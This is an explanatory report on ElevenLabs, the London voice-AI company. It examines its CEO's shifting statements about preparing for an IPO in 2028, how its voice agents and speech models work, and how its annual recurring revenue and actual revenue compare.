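# ElevenLabs and its goal of starting IPO preparations in 2028

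## What the chief executive said, and what he had said before

On 3 November 2026 Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive of ElevenLabs, said it would be a good goal to start preparing in 2028 for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. He gave no date for the IPO itself. He was speaking to Bloomberg's Tom Mackenzie at Bloomberg Tech, an event in London. ElevenLabs is a private company in London that makes artificial intelligence (AI) models for speech and other audio.

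Staniszewski was keen on an IPO but played down its importance. "We'd love to IPO, build a public company," he said, according to Dina (2026) in *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO*, a report for the technology news site The Next Web. He added that an IPO was "a step in the journey" and not an end in itself. Dina gives the year only in paraphrase, writing that the company "could start preparing" in 2028. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, reports that he called a 2028 start "a good goal" without committing to a listing date. Neither "a good goal" nor the weaker "could" commits ElevenLabs to starting that year.

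IPO preparation is the accounting, legal and organisational work a company does before it files to sell shares to the public. Once that work is done, the company is ready to file. The listing, when its shares begin to trade, comes later. Staniszewski has given dates for different stages of this process at different times, so his statements are harder to compare than they seem.

In the same interview, he predicted that within three to five years, people dealing with a business will assume they are talking to an AI unless they learn otherwise. If he is right, ElevenLabs may well be selling its shares while the market for AI that talks to customers is still forming.

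### The company and some terms

Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski, friends since high school in Warsaw, founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. Staniszewski had studied mathematics at Imperial College London and worked as a deployment engineer at the American data company Palantir, according to *目标估值2200亿！曝英国AI语音创企寻求新融资* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Dąbkowski had studied engineering at Oxford, taken a master's degree at Cambridge and worked on machine learning at Google. The idea for the company came from the foreign films they watched as children. Polish distributors traditionally use a *lektor*, a single male announcer who reads every character's lines in the same flat voice, and the two founders wanted software that could translate a film while keeping the actors' own voices and emotions. They released their first text-to-speech model in January 2023,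 according to *ElevenLabs Upcoming IPO*, a page from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Customers now use the company's models to narrate audiobooks, translate adverts and run AI agents in call centres.

Reports on the company's prospects use three further terms. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the repeating revenue a company would receive in a year at its current rate. ElevenLabs reported ARR of $600 million in September 2026, so its repeating revenue was running at about $50 million a month, but it did not necessarily earn $600 million over the previous twelve months. A valuation is the price per share in the latest deal multiplied by the total number of shares. A tender offer is an organised sale in which investors buy existing shares, here from employees, so the company receives no new money.

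In September 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced that investors had bought $300 million of shares in an employee tender offer, at a price that valued the company at $22 billion. The investors bought roughly 1.4% of ElevenLabs, and the valuation applies the price they paid to the rest of the company. A tender offer also lets employees sell shares while the company is still private, which removes one common reason to hurry to an IPO.

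### The earlier timetables

Staniszewski was already discussing an IPO in July 2025, in an interview with the American business broadcaster CNBC. PYMNTS's *Voice AI Startup ElevenLabs Plans to Add Hubs Around the World* reported that he planned to launch one within the next five years, "if the market is right". The business news site BeBeez covered the same interview and quoted him at more length: "we would like to be ready for an IPO in that time." A launch within five years would put the shares on an exchange by July 2030, whereas being ready by then would only require the company to have finished its preparations. Staniszewski's quoted words describe readiness, and he made even the wish to become a public company depend on the market.

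In February 2026 he mentioned an IPO again, without giving a date. ElevenLabs had just raised $500 million in its Series D, a late round of private funding, and Staniszewski ended his statement on the deal with "as we build toward IPO and beyond" (Tech.eu, *ElevenLabs raises $500M, says building towards IPO*). The phrase is weak evidence of his plans. Venture investors usually get their money back by selling their shares after an IPO or in a takeover, so a founder who has just raised money from them has good reason to mention that an IPO is coming.

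Staniszewski gave a narrower timetable in March 2026, at the 26th Capital Market Conference in Bukowina Tatrzańska, southern Poland. He said he wanted ElevenLabs to be "IPO-ready" in two to three years, in the words of Forge, which cites Bloomberg's report of the remark. Poland's Chamber of Brokerage Houses held the conference from 8 to 11 March, according to KDPW (2026), the country's central securities depository. Brokers, regulators and Warsaw Stock Exchange officials had gathered to discuss, among other things, how to persuade more companies to list. Staniszewski told them that a Warsaw listing was one possibility.

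In September, the American technology publication The Information ran the headline *ElevenLabs Hires CFO, Eyes 2028 IPO* and wrote that the company "eyes a possible IPO". The Information does not attribute the year to Staniszewski in the headline or the summary under it. The reporters may have heard it from someone close to the company or worked it out from what he said in March, so it deserves less weight than his own statements. ElevenLabs did not mention an IPO in its own notice of the hiring, although Staniszewski praised the new finance chief's "valuable experience as CFO of a public company".

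### Whether the date has slipped

Staniszewski's timeline appears to have moved earlier, then later. In July 2025 it ran to mid-2030 at the latest. In March 2026 it was "two to three years", or between March 2028 and March 2029, which made the latest date for being ready more than a year earlier. In November he said the preparations would begin in 2028. Taken literally, this moves the plan later, since a company that starts preparing in 2028 is unlikely to be ready by March of that year.

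Whether a 2028 start fits his earlier statements depends on how long the preparation takes. If it takes one year, starting in January 2028 would make ElevenLabs ready in January 2029, just inside the window he gave in March, but starting in July would miss that window by four months. If it takes two years, a January start would miss the March window by ten months but still fall within five years of the CNBC interview. Only a late start combined with slow work, such as two years of preparation from December 2028, would also miss the five-year target. The literal reading is therefore hard to reconcile with what he said in March, but it fits what he said in 2025 fairly well.

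Staniszewski may instead have been using "preparation" loosely, as people do in conference interviews. In the broad sense, ElevenLabs had arguably begun already. It had hired a finance chief who helped take his previous employer public, and The Information counted it among the startups "laying the groundwork for their own public offerings". If that groundwork does not count as preparation, he must have meant that he wants to start the final, formal stage in 2028. In that stage, a company chooses its banks and writes its prospectus, a document reviewed by a regulator that discloses the company's accounts, business and risks. With the accounts already in order, this can take months instead of years. A listing at the end of 2028 or during 2029 would then still be possible, and everything he has said since March would be consistent.

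It is hard to choose between the two readings on this evidence. The loose one fits better with what the company has been doing. But if the chief executive still expected to be ready in the first half of 2028, he could easily have told the Bloomberg interviewer, and by all but one of the accounts he talked about starting instead. He may also have had a reason to be vaguer. In 2025 he had said an IPO would depend on the market, and at the time of the London event, according to Dina, citing Bloomberg's report, doubts about the returns on AI spending were weighing on share prices.

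That mood may not have lasted the month. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation, Bloomberg says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 25 November Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had held the largest IPO on record and brought its early backers huge gains. If Staniszewski's caution came from the market, he could drop it as quickly as he adopted it. A modest slip in the timeline since March, from some time in 2028 to 2029 or a little later, seems somewhat more likely than no slip. One remark, known mostly in paraphrase, does not support a firmer conclusion.

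### How the start of preparations became an IPO

Readers of later news reports may come away with an earlier date. At the end of November, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ElevenLabs was in early talks to raise more private money. Several journalists who retold that story added a line about the IPO. Stanciuc kept the original meaning and wrote that the company could start preparing for an IPO in 2028.

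The Polish business daily Puls Biznesu printed two versions of the timeline on one page. In *ElevenLabs celuje w wycenę 33 mld USD*, Stasiuk (2026) wrote in both the introduction and the last paragraph that IPO preparations might begin in 2028. But according to the caption under Staniszewski's photograph, he had announced that the company "może ruszyć z IPO w 2028 r." (could go ahead with an IPO in 2028). The IPO dates implied by the two versions could differ by a year or two.

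杨 changed the meaning in another way. In the Chinese article, the company hopes to complete its preparations step by step, with 2028 as the target, while the IPO date remains open. This makes 2028 the end of the preparations rather than the beginning. If this version were correct, nothing would have slipped since March. It is probably a translation mistake, because 杨 was compiling the piece from Bloomberg's reporting, and Dina, Sacra, Stanciuc and Stasiuk all have the company starting in 2028. But Dina credits the Bloomberg reporter Yazhou Sun, and Stasiuk shares a byline with the agency, so the four are to a large extent repeating a single account, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

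Much the same had happened to the March remark. According to dev.ua's *ElevenLabs is preparing for an IPO in the next 2-3 years*, the company "has begun preparations" and plans to be fully public within two to three years. Staniszewski had spoken of being ready in that time, not of being listed. And if preparations had begun by March 2026, they could not also begin in 2028, unless he meant different things by "preparations". In a single sentence, Forge goes from saying that the company aims to be "IPO-ready" to describing a potential public offering around 2028 or 2029. Forge runs a market in private shares and its readers might buy them, so it benefits if they think an IPO is near.

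The pattern goes back to the first interview, when PYMNTS wrote of launching an IPO, although Staniszewski's quoted words were about being ready for one. Most of these errors probably come from the need to be brief, since "plans an IPO" fits in a headline or a caption, unlike "would consider it a good goal to start preparing for an IPO." But they all make the IPO sound closer or more certain than Staniszewski described.

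## What ElevenLabs sells and how it works

ElevenLabs' first product was text to speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio. The company says its fastest-growing product is ElevenAgents, a platform on which businesses build voice agents. A voice agent is an AI system that can hold a spoken conversation, including by phone, and act on it, for example by changing a booking. An agent uses most of ElevenLabs' speech technology and a language model, which usually comes from another provider.

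### A call to change a booking

Suppose a customer phones a restaurant and says, "I've got a table on Friday at eight, could I move it to... Saturday?" ElevenLabs receives the voice as a stream of audio, and its speech-to-text model, Scribe, transcribes it as it arrives. Limebear writes in *Interaction models*, an article on the company's website, that the transcript runs about 150 milliseconds behind the voice, so most of the sentence is already text when the caller stops talking. That figure is for Scribe v2 Realtime. A newer version, Scribe v3 Live, makes fewer errors and accepts a list of up to 10,000 terms, such as dish names, but ElevenLabs gives no total delay for it in its release notes.

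The system must then decide whether the caller has finished. If it relied only on a fixed length of silence, a short wait would cut the caller off at the pause before "Saturday", while a longer one would leave a gap after every sentence. ElevenLabs' system also considers the words, and "could I move it to" is clearly unfinished. According to *Conversation flow*, a page of ElevenLabs' developer documentation, the restaurant can set its agent to eager, normal or patient and change the setting during the call, perhaps to patient while the caller reads out a phone number. The documentation gives no delay in milliseconds for any setting.

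ElevenLabs uses "speculative turn-taking" to reduce the wait for a reply. Its *Interaction models for natural human AI communication* explains that the language model starts on a reply while the caller is silent, before the system is sure that the caller has finished. If the caller carries on, the system can discard the draft, but an action is harder to undo. If the agent has already given up the Friday table when the caller adds "but only if you have something by the window", the table may be gone. Deepgram, a rival speech company, has a setting for this problem, which developers have to turn on themselves. Its *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed* explains that the agent can hold a request to outside software until the caller has definitely finished, and discard it if the caller keeps talking.

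The language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, then writes the reply using the transcript, the conversation so far, the restaurant's instructions and any records the system has fetched. To change the booking, it writes a structured request, or "tool call", which the platform sends to the restaurant's reservation software. The agent can keep talking while the software processes the request, and the model receives the result as more text to use.

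If the language model is slow, the agent can fill the silence with a phrase. The standard one is "Hhmmmm...yeah." This feature is off by default, but ElevenLabs recommends a three-second timer for businesses that want it. The company once reported a delay of less than 150 milliseconds to the first sentence for one small language model, Qwen3-30b-a3b. It no longer lists that model, and larger ones generally take longer.

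Text to speech begins once the language model has written enough words and a comma, so the caller may hear "Yes, I can do Saturday at eight," while the model is still writing about the window. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) reports that Eleven v4 Turbo, the version for live conversation, takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to produce its first speech. The model's own computation takes up about 100 milliseconds of that. If the caller interrupts, the agent stops, although the restaurant can set it to ignore an "okay" or "mm-hmm".

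| Stage of the call | Delay given by ElevenLabs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the last words | About 150 ms | Scribe v2 Realtime |
| Deciding that the caller has finished | None given | Depends on the chosen setting |
| Starting the reply | Under 150 ms | One small language model, no longer listed |
| Changing the booking | None given | Depends on the restaurant's software |
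| Producing the first speech | About 150 ms | Eleven v4 Turbo, median |
| **Sum of the figures given** | **About 450 ms** | |

The caller would wait longer than 450 milliseconds, because the phone network, the reservation software and the decision about the pause all add time. Limebear says the whole cycle can run "in under a second depending on configuration", which would leave about 550 milliseconds for the steps that have no timing figure. That seems achievable for a simple request and a small language model, but a large model that reasons before it answers could use all of that time by itself.

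The company has also given a much lower figure. It says its agents "are optimized for" a turnaround of under 100 milliseconds on internal benchmarks, and it is aiming for under 200 milliseconds on the telephone. But by its own account, transcription alone takes more than 100 milliseconds. ElevenLabs does not define "turnaround", so the measurement may start only after the system has used the caller's silence to prepare an answer. Under a second is a more believable figure for what a caller experiences. Staniszewski and Dabkowski also compare v4 Turbo's 100 milliseconds with the average pause between two people talking, but a caller has to wait for the other stages too.

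### How text becomes a particular person's voice

ElevenLabs has said little about how its speech models work. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 has "an entirely new architecture" but do not describe it. CosyVoice 2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is better documented. Anyone can download its trained parameters, and Du and colleagues (2024) explained its design in a technical report, *CosyVoice 2*. Eleven v4 may work differently, but CosyVoice 2's general approach is common in modern text to speech.

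A digital recording is a long list of numbers, 24,000 for each second of CosyVoice 2's output. Predicting them one by one would be slow, so the system represents each second of speech as 25 audio tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of 6,561. A language model learns from recordings with transcripts to continue a piece of text with the tokens of somebody reading it aloud, much as a chatbot continues a question with an answer.

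Two more models turn the tokens into sound. The first converts them into a spectrogram, which shows how strong the sound is at each pitch over time, and the second converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. To speak before the text is complete, CosyVoice 2 alternates between reading five text tokens (short pieces of words) and producing fifteen audio tokens, or 0.6 seconds of speech. A voice agent needs a similar method to start speaking a sentence before the rest of it is written.

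Voice cloning, making a synthetic voice that imitates a particular person, needs only a small addition. In Du and colleagues' design, the audio tokens carry mainly the words and the way of speaking, and much less of the sound of the individual voice. To clone someone's voice, the system places a short recording of them, as tokens with a transcript, before the new text. The language model then continues as if the same person were still talking, with a similar rhythm and intonation. The model that makes the spectrogram uses the recording and a list of numbers summarising the speaker's voice to reproduce its sound. The models' parameters do not change. A few seconds of audio are enough because the system has already learned from many speakers how voices differ.

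Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026), a Turkish report on the launch, says that v4 can clone a voice from a ten-second recording. Staniszewski and Dabkowski credit "a new method for capturing speakers' identities", which they again do not explain. They also say that a voice recorded in one language can speak the other supported languages with a native accent.

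ElevenLabs also sells "professional" voice clones. To make one, it fine-tunes the model by training it further on one person's recordings, which does change the parameters. This takes more work than making an instant clone, but the model can learn habits of speech that a ten-second sample may not contain.

### A chain of models or a single one

The restaurant's call ran through a chain of separate models. A speech-to-speech model takes in the caller's voice and produces a spoken answer by itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) announced one such model together with support for phone calls, so the restaurant could use that model instead of the chain.

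The chain loses mostly tone of voice. "Saturday's fine, I suppose" looks the same in a transcript whether the caller is cheerful or annoyed. Scribe can note laughs and pauses, and Limebear says ElevenLabs' components pass each other "rich context, not just data". But in Limebear's example, a tense call about a cancelled flight, the agent recognises the customer's frustration from the words. Mistakes also carry from one step to the next. If Scribe writes "Sunday" for "Saturday", a language model that receives only text cannot check the recording.

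In return, the business can replace and inspect each part. It can change the language model and keep the voice, or the reverse. The reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so software can check it against the restaurant's rules, and staff can later trace an error to the transcript or the reply. This matters even more to a bank or an insurer. A single model has fewer handovers to slow it down and can respond to how something was said, but the business can't replace its speech recognition, reasoning or voice separately.

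The chain looks like the better choice for changing a booking, because getting the day right matters more than noticing a sigh. The choice is less clear for a distressed caller. In its own comparison of the two products, ElevenLabs concedes that OpenAI "offers strengths in emotional understanding". This concession is more credible than the company's praise for its own design, because a company has little reason to flatter a competitor.

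ElevenLabs has recently begun to offer something that looks like a single model. It opened Eleven Realtime, in versions called Mini and Max, to all customers after a gradual release that started on 19 October 2026. ElevenLabs' *Models* calls each "an ElevenLabs model built for low-latency voice conversation", but adds that the company manages the language model, text to speech and speech recognition settings for the customer. This suggests that Realtime is a packaged chain of separate models. The release notes support that reading, because Realtime agents keep the sliders that adjust a synthetic voice. ElevenLabs does not say which it is. The answer has some importance for investors, because a speech-to-speech model of its own, unlike a packaged chain, would make the company less dependent on outside language models.

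### Whose language model it is

ElevenLabs builds the transcription, turn-taking and text-to-speech systems used in the call. The language model, which determines the replies and how the booking is handled, normally comes from another company. ElevenLabs lists more than 40 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also runs five models trained by Nvidia, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba on its own servers. A business can also connect its own language model.

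This doesn't quite fit the company's marketing. When it announced the September share sale, it credited "owning the full stack" for how quickly it improves. Staniszewski and Dabkowski complain that other agent builders "stitch together models and software from different vendors". ElevenLabs does own the speech technology at both ends of the call, but between them it also combines some technology from different vendors.

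ElevenLabs depends on other companies' models, but it spreads that dependence over several suppliers. If one provider fails during a call, the platform can switch the conversation to another provider's model. A business that turns this backup off risks having its calls end abruptly. ElevenLabs also removes older models. It scheduled two of Google's older Gemini models for removal on 30 November 2026 and began moving agents to newer ones two weeks earlier. The agents keep running, but a restaurant that had tested its instructions on the old model would want to test them again.

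ElevenLabs passes on the price of outside language models without a markup, so it has to make its money on the rest of the call. If those models become more expensive, customers' bills rise before ElevenLabs' profits are affected, though the service may become harder to sell. A more uncomfortable problem is that OpenAI is both a supplier and a competitor. It can sell the restaurant a complete voice agent, and ElevenLabs' customers help pay for OpenAI's language models. ElevenLabs would probably have to list this as a risk in its prospectus.

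Two plans from November could make any one supplier less important. Murphy (2026), in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, reports that ElevenLabs previewed an Interaction Engine that can choose a language model for each part of a conversation. A cheap model might identify the caller's request, and a more capable one could take over if the request was complicated. The company also said that in the coming months it would help businesses fine-tune certain open-source language models on data from their own calls. A restaurant chain with a model tuned to its bookings would need OpenAI or Google less, though ElevenLabs would still rely on others to train the original model.

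### The rest of the range

Businesses that want only one of the models can buy access through ElevenLabs' application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text and get speech back, or the reverse. Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo, released on 28 September 2026, are the current text-to-speech models. Both cover more than 90 languages. The full v4 suits narration and other work where nobody is waiting for a reply, and Turbo suits agents. Users can direct the delivery with notes in the text, such as "[laughs]" or "[said angrily in French accent]". An older model, Flash v2.5, takes only about 75 milliseconds of computation but covers only 32 languages.

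Scribe v3 transcribes recordings, and Scribe v3 Live transcribes speech as it happens. ElevenLabs reports that v3 makes 27% fewer word errors than v2 across 102 languages on FLEURS, a standard test. FLEURS consists of people reading sentences aloud, so the result does not measure Scribe's accuracy with callers in noisy places. A medical version is meant to tell apart drug names such as cycloserine, which treats tuberculosis, and cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system.

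ElevenLabs sells ElevenCreative to people who make audio and video. It offers voice, music, sound effects, images and video in one place. Customers can use it to produce an audiobook, generate music from a written description or add a soundtrack to a video. Its dubbing tool translates recordings into other languages and can use a customer's own verified voice clones. This brings the company close to its founders' original idea of replacing the Polish *lektor*. In June 2026, ElevenLabs released an audiobook of *The Odyssey* in an AI version of Michael Caine's voice.

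A producer can listen to a dubbed film or a narration and correct it before release, so quality matters more than speed. A phone agent has to get a restaurant booking right while the caller waits, and it depends on the restaurant's software as well as its own models. But once a business has connected an agent to its records and phone lines, replacing it is harder than choosing another narrator.

### How much customers use the agents

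ElevenLabs says its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week. ElevenLabs (2026) first gave the figure on 2 September, when it announced a new head of sales, and repeated it at the end of the month, adding that it was three times February's level. If the company's figures are right, its agents handled about five million conversations a week in February and roughly 1,500 new ones every minute by September.

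It does not say what counts as a conversation, or how many callers hung up after a few seconds or asked for a human. ElevenAgents also works by text, including on WhatsApp and by email, so the total may include exchanges in which nobody spoke. The growth is more informative than the total if ElevenLabs counted the same way in both months.

The company also claims that voice agents resolve issues 31% faster than chat agents on average. It cites only "a recent analysis of our customers" and does not disclose how many customers or conversations it examined, over what period, or what it counted as resolving an issue. The figure could mean that voice agents take 31% less time, which would turn a ten-minute chat into a call of just under seven minutes, or that they work at 1.31 times the speed, which would make the call just over seven and a half minutes.

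The comparison could also mislead if the chat times include minutes when customers were away from their screens. Someone who takes twenty minutes to reply makes the chat agent look slow, whereas a caller usually stays on the line. Customers may also call about quick problems and use chat for complicated ones that involve attaching documents. A fair test would assign similar requests to voice or chat at random and report how many were solved as well as how long they took. The 31% figure also compares two kinds of software, but a restaurant deciding whether to let an agent answer its phone would learn more from a comparison with the person who answers it now.

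## How much ElevenLabs earns, and how that is counted

ElevenLabs charges mostly by use, but the revenue figure it publishes is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which suits companies that charge fixed subscriptions. Its actual revenue over any twelve months is considerably lower than its ARR, and the only figure for its profit is an outside estimate.

### How customers pay

*Flexible pricing for your needs*, ElevenLabs' price list as of November 2026, has a rate for each product. Eleven v4 costs $0.08 per 1,000 characters of text, which is about a minute of speech. Eleven v4 Turbo costs half as much. Transcription costs $0.20 an hour for recordings and $0.22 for live speech, and generated music costs $0.15 a minute. Dubbing starts at $0.33 a minute with the older model and costs $2.20 with the newer one. A conversation with one of the Realtime models costs a business $0.08 a minute, plus the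 cost of the language model.

Customers can pay these rates as they go or take a monthly plan with an allowance.

| Plan | Price per month | Eleven v4 characters included | Calls at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Starter | $6 | 75,000 | 6 |
| Creator | $22 | 275,000 | 10 |
| Pro | $99 | 1,238,000 | 20 |
| Scale | $299 | 3,738,000 | 30 |
| Business | $990 | 12,375,000 | 40 |

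ElevenLabs' larger plans give no discount on speech. At $0.08 per thousand characters, every paid plan's price is within a few cents of the value of its allowance. A subscription is therefore closer to prepaid credit than to a flat fee for unlimited use. Business subscribers mainly gain capacity, since they can run 40 calls at once. On any plan, calls above the limit cost double.

Large organisations negotiate their own contracts, with custom terms on data protection, reliability and support. ElevenLabs publishes no prices for these contracts, so its list rates are a poor guide to what a bank or a telephone company pays.

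The November list prices are 20% lower than those in June, when, according to Puter's *ElevenLabs API Pricing* (2026), the best speech models cost $0.10 per thousand characters and the fast ones $0.05. An older Japanese version of ElevenLabs' price list has the same June rates, and its allowances are a fifth smaller than today's. Subscribers who stayed on the same plan kept paying the same amount and got 25% more speech, while pay-as-you-go customers' bills fell by a fifth unless they used more. The price cut can therefore immediately reduce revenue from pay-as-you-go customers without changing revenue from subscribers.

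### ARR when customers pay by use

ARR is simple to work out for a Creator subscriber, who pays $22 a month, or $264 a year if they stay. It is harder to work out for a customer who pays by the minute. Suppose a restaurant group's agents talk for 100,000 minutes in December, when people book Christmas parties, and 40,000 minutes in January. At $0.08 a minute, the group pays $8,000 for December and $3,200 for January. Multiplying by twelve gives an ARR of $96,000 based on December or $38,400 based on January. If the group's contract commits it to only 30,000 minutes a month, a cautious accountant might count $28,800.

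All three figures are defensible, and no accounting standard specifies which to use, because ARR is not an accounting measure. ElevenLabs announces its ARR without explaining its method. The uncertainty is much smaller than in the restaurant example, because thousands of customers have busy months at different times, which steadies the total. Some uncertainty remains, particularly as the company moves further towards charging by use. Stripe, the payments company, announced in 2026 that ElevenLabs had adopted its usage-based billing for new pay-as-you-go plans, which customers can leave at any time.

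Fees for outside language models also complicate the count. According to an older ElevenLabs pricing page, the cost of an agent's session depends on its length and on the language model's fees, which the company deducts from the customer's credits. If a minute of conversation costs eight cents and the language model adds two, ElevenLabs collects ten cents but passes two on to a company such as OpenAI or Google. It could count either eight or ten cents as revenue. Under accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on whether ElevenLabs controls the language model service before the customer receives it. ElevenLabs would have to state its policy in a prospectus.

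### The record since 2024

Most of the ARR figures come from Staniszewski himself. *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026) reports the account he gave in January, in which ElevenLabs took 20 months to reach $100 million of ARR, ten more to reach $200 million, and another five to reach its latest figure, over $330 million at the end of 2025. Those 35 months match the time from the first model's release in January 2023 to December 2025, so his account is at least consistent.

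It would put the $100 million mark around September 2024. A news digest from stephenvantran (2025) dates it to October, and Asplund estimated in *ElevenLabs at $90M ARR* that the company was still $10 million short that month. The difference is only weeks. In September 2025, ElevenLabs confirmed in *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation* that ARR had passed $200 million earlier that year and said it would probably exceed $300 million by the end of the year.

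ElevenLabs later changed its figure for the end of 2025. When it announced on 5 May 2026 that it had passed $500 million, it put the end-of-2025 figure at $350 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue* (2026). TechAfrica News' *ElevenLabs Hits $500M ARR as Global Investors Back Conversational AI Expansion* (2026) gives the same number. This does not strictly contradict the earlier figure of "over $330 million", which the company published on 12 January, perhaps before it had finished counting December's usage.

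Enterprise DNA (2026), a minor site reporting on Staniszewski's CNBC interview, mixed the two versions. It said that ARR rose by $100 million in the first quarter, from about $330 million to about $450 million. An increase of $100 million gives $450 million only if ARR started at $350 million, which suggests that the company was using the higher figure by then.

It is much less certain when ElevenLabs reached $600 million. Sacra estimates that it did so in June. In early July, the podcaster Jason Calacanis put the current rate near $600 million while on stage with Staniszewski in Paris. Staniszewski did not dispute the figure, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs*. This is weak evidence, because few chief executives would publicly correct a flattering figure. The company itself did not report $600 million until September.

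The $700 million figure comes from a single unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg in November. Stanciuc notes that ElevenLabs declined to comment. Sacra gives the same figure for November but may have taken it from the Bloomberg story.

| Date | ARR | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September or October 2024 | $100 million | Staniszewski; the month is an inference |
| July or August 2025 | $200 million | Staniszewski; the month is an inference |
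| End of 2025 | Over $330 million, later $350 million | ElevenLabs, in January and May 2026 |
| By 5 May 2026 | Over $500 million | ElevenLabs |
| Between June and September 2026 | $600 million | Sacra for June, ElevenLabs in September |
| November 2026 | $700 million | One unnamed person, through Bloomberg |

### Whether growth has slowed

ElevenLabs added about $10 million of ARR a month as it grew from $100 million to $200 million, and about $26 million a month in the last five months of 2025. From January to April 2026 it added an average of about $42 million a month, or $37.5 million if ARR was $350 million at the start of the year. The monthly average after April depends on when ARR passed $600 million.

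| Average ARR added per month | If it passed $600 million at the end of June | If it passed $600 million in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of April to $600 million | $50 million | About $22 million |
| From $600 million to $700 million in late November | About $20 million | About $40 million |
| Whole period | About $29 million | About $29 million |

With the June date, growth was still accelerating in early summer and then fell by more than half. With the September date, growth was slow over the summer and returned to its spring pace by autumn. An investor would much prefer the September version, because the most recent months are the best guide to the next ones.

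The average for the whole period is the same either way, and it is lower than in the spring. To match even the lower spring rate of $37.5 million, ElevenLabs would have had to pass $700 million by about 10 October. That is possible, because Bloomberg's source said only that ARR had reached that level, not when. But it would mean that the $600 million reported in September was already well out of date. Growth seems likely to have slowed somewhat since April, though it is unclear whether the slowdown had ended by November.

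The June date has somewhat better support, since an outside estimate and the conversation in Paris both point to early summer, but neither is strong evidence. If ARR had passed $600 million in June and kept rising by $20 million a month, it would have been about $650 million by mid-September. The company might have been expected to mention that larger number, though companies often prefer round ones.

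Even in the less favourable version, ARR doubled in the eleven months to November. It grew by about half in the first four months of 2026 and by 40% over the next seven, a slowdown that is sharper in percentage terms than in dollars. The price cut may explain a little of the slowdown, because customers who pay by use now have to buy 25% more speech for ElevenLabs to earn the same amount.

### The shift towards large customers

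In September 2026 ElevenLabs said that large organisations accounted for 55% of its revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. The rest comes from "self-serve" customers, who sign up on the website without speaking to a salesperson. If the same percentages apply to ARR, ARR from large customers rose from roughly $80 million to $330 million in that year, while ARR from self-serve customers rose from about $120 million to $270 million. Business from the creators and small developers who were the company's first market is still growing, but business from large customers has grown about twice as fast.

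The 40% figure seems low compared with what the company was saying at the time. In its September 2025 announcement, ElevenLabs described itself as "rapidly approaching a 50/50 revenue split" between the two groups, which a company at 40% could say with some optimism. But ElevenLabs has since edited the announcement, which now mentions the launch of Eleven v4, a model released a year later, so the quoted wording may not be original. Forbes' *How a Tiny Polish Startup Became the Multi-Billion Dollar Voice of AI*, from 1 December 2025, put the corporate share at around half. Either the share rose very quickly that autumn, or "enterprise", "large organisations" and "corporates" cover slightly different customers. If the true share was already near half, it shifted by about five percentage points over the year instead of fifteen.

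Voice agents account for much of the change. ElevenLabs says that the ARR of ElevenAgents more than tripled between February and September 2026, without giving the amount. Total ARR rose from about $400 million to $600 million over those months. If agents had produced all of that increase by tripling, their ARR would have gone from about $100 million to $300 million. It can't have been much higher than that unless the rest of the business shrank or the September total was out of date.

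The number of conversations also tripled over the same period, so the company's income per conversation seems to have stayed about the same. Its agents handle 15 million conversations a week, or about 780 million a year. If the average conversation lasted three minutes at the list price of $0.08 a minute, the agents would bring in about $187 million a year before language model fees. The three minutes are a guess, and large customers probably pay less than the list price, but the estimate is well below the $300 million limit.

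Large customers appeal to investors because they tend to sign longer contracts and find it harder to leave once an agent is connected to their systems. Revenue from them is more likely to recur than revenue from an author who subscribes for one audiobook. It may also be less predictable from month to month, since an insurer's call volume can jump after a storm. Any minimum payments these contracts require matter more for judging ARR than the 55% enterprise share, but ElevenLabs does not report them alongside that share.

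### From ARR to actual revenue

A fast-growing company earns less in a year than its ARR at the end of that year, because its ARR was lower for most of the year. If ElevenLabs reached the reported $100 million of ARR at the end of October 2024 and $200 million at the end of August 2025, with steady growth in between, it started 2025 at about $120 million. Sacra's figure of 175% growth for 2025 implies the same starting point.

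From January to August, ARR would have averaged $160 million, yielding about $107 million in revenue. From September to December, it would have climbed from $200 million to $330 million, averaging $265 million and yielding about $88 million. Revenue for 2025 would therefore total about $195 million, or 59% of the year-end ARR. If ElevenLabs reached $200 million and $330 million a month earlier, as Staniszewski's count of months suggests, the total would be about $207 million.

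Headline writers often skip this distinction. Gülen's headline gives ElevenLabs "$330 million in annual revenue", and Music Business Worldwide's gives it more than $500 million. By the same method, the company earned roughly $290 million in the twelve months before it announced the $500 million figure.

The gap narrows as growth slows. For the twelve months to the end of November 2026, the method gives revenue of $505 million to $530 million, about three-quarters of the reported $700 million, depending on when ElevenLabs reached the $600 million mark. The estimate also relies on Bloomberg's unnamed source and assumes that ElevenLabs' ARR is close to twelve times what it bills in a month. If its ARR includes contracts that customers have signed but not yet begun to use, actual revenue would be lower.

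The $195 million estimate can be checked against a Forbes story, which put ElevenLabs' revenue for the "trailing" (latest) twelve months at $193 million. The two figures are close, but they cover different periods. The story was published on 1 December, so its figure cannot include revenue from December, which was probably ElevenLabs' highest-earning month up to then. For the twelve months to the end of November, the estimation method gives $178 million to $191 million, and for the twelve months to the end of October, only $164 million to $176 million.

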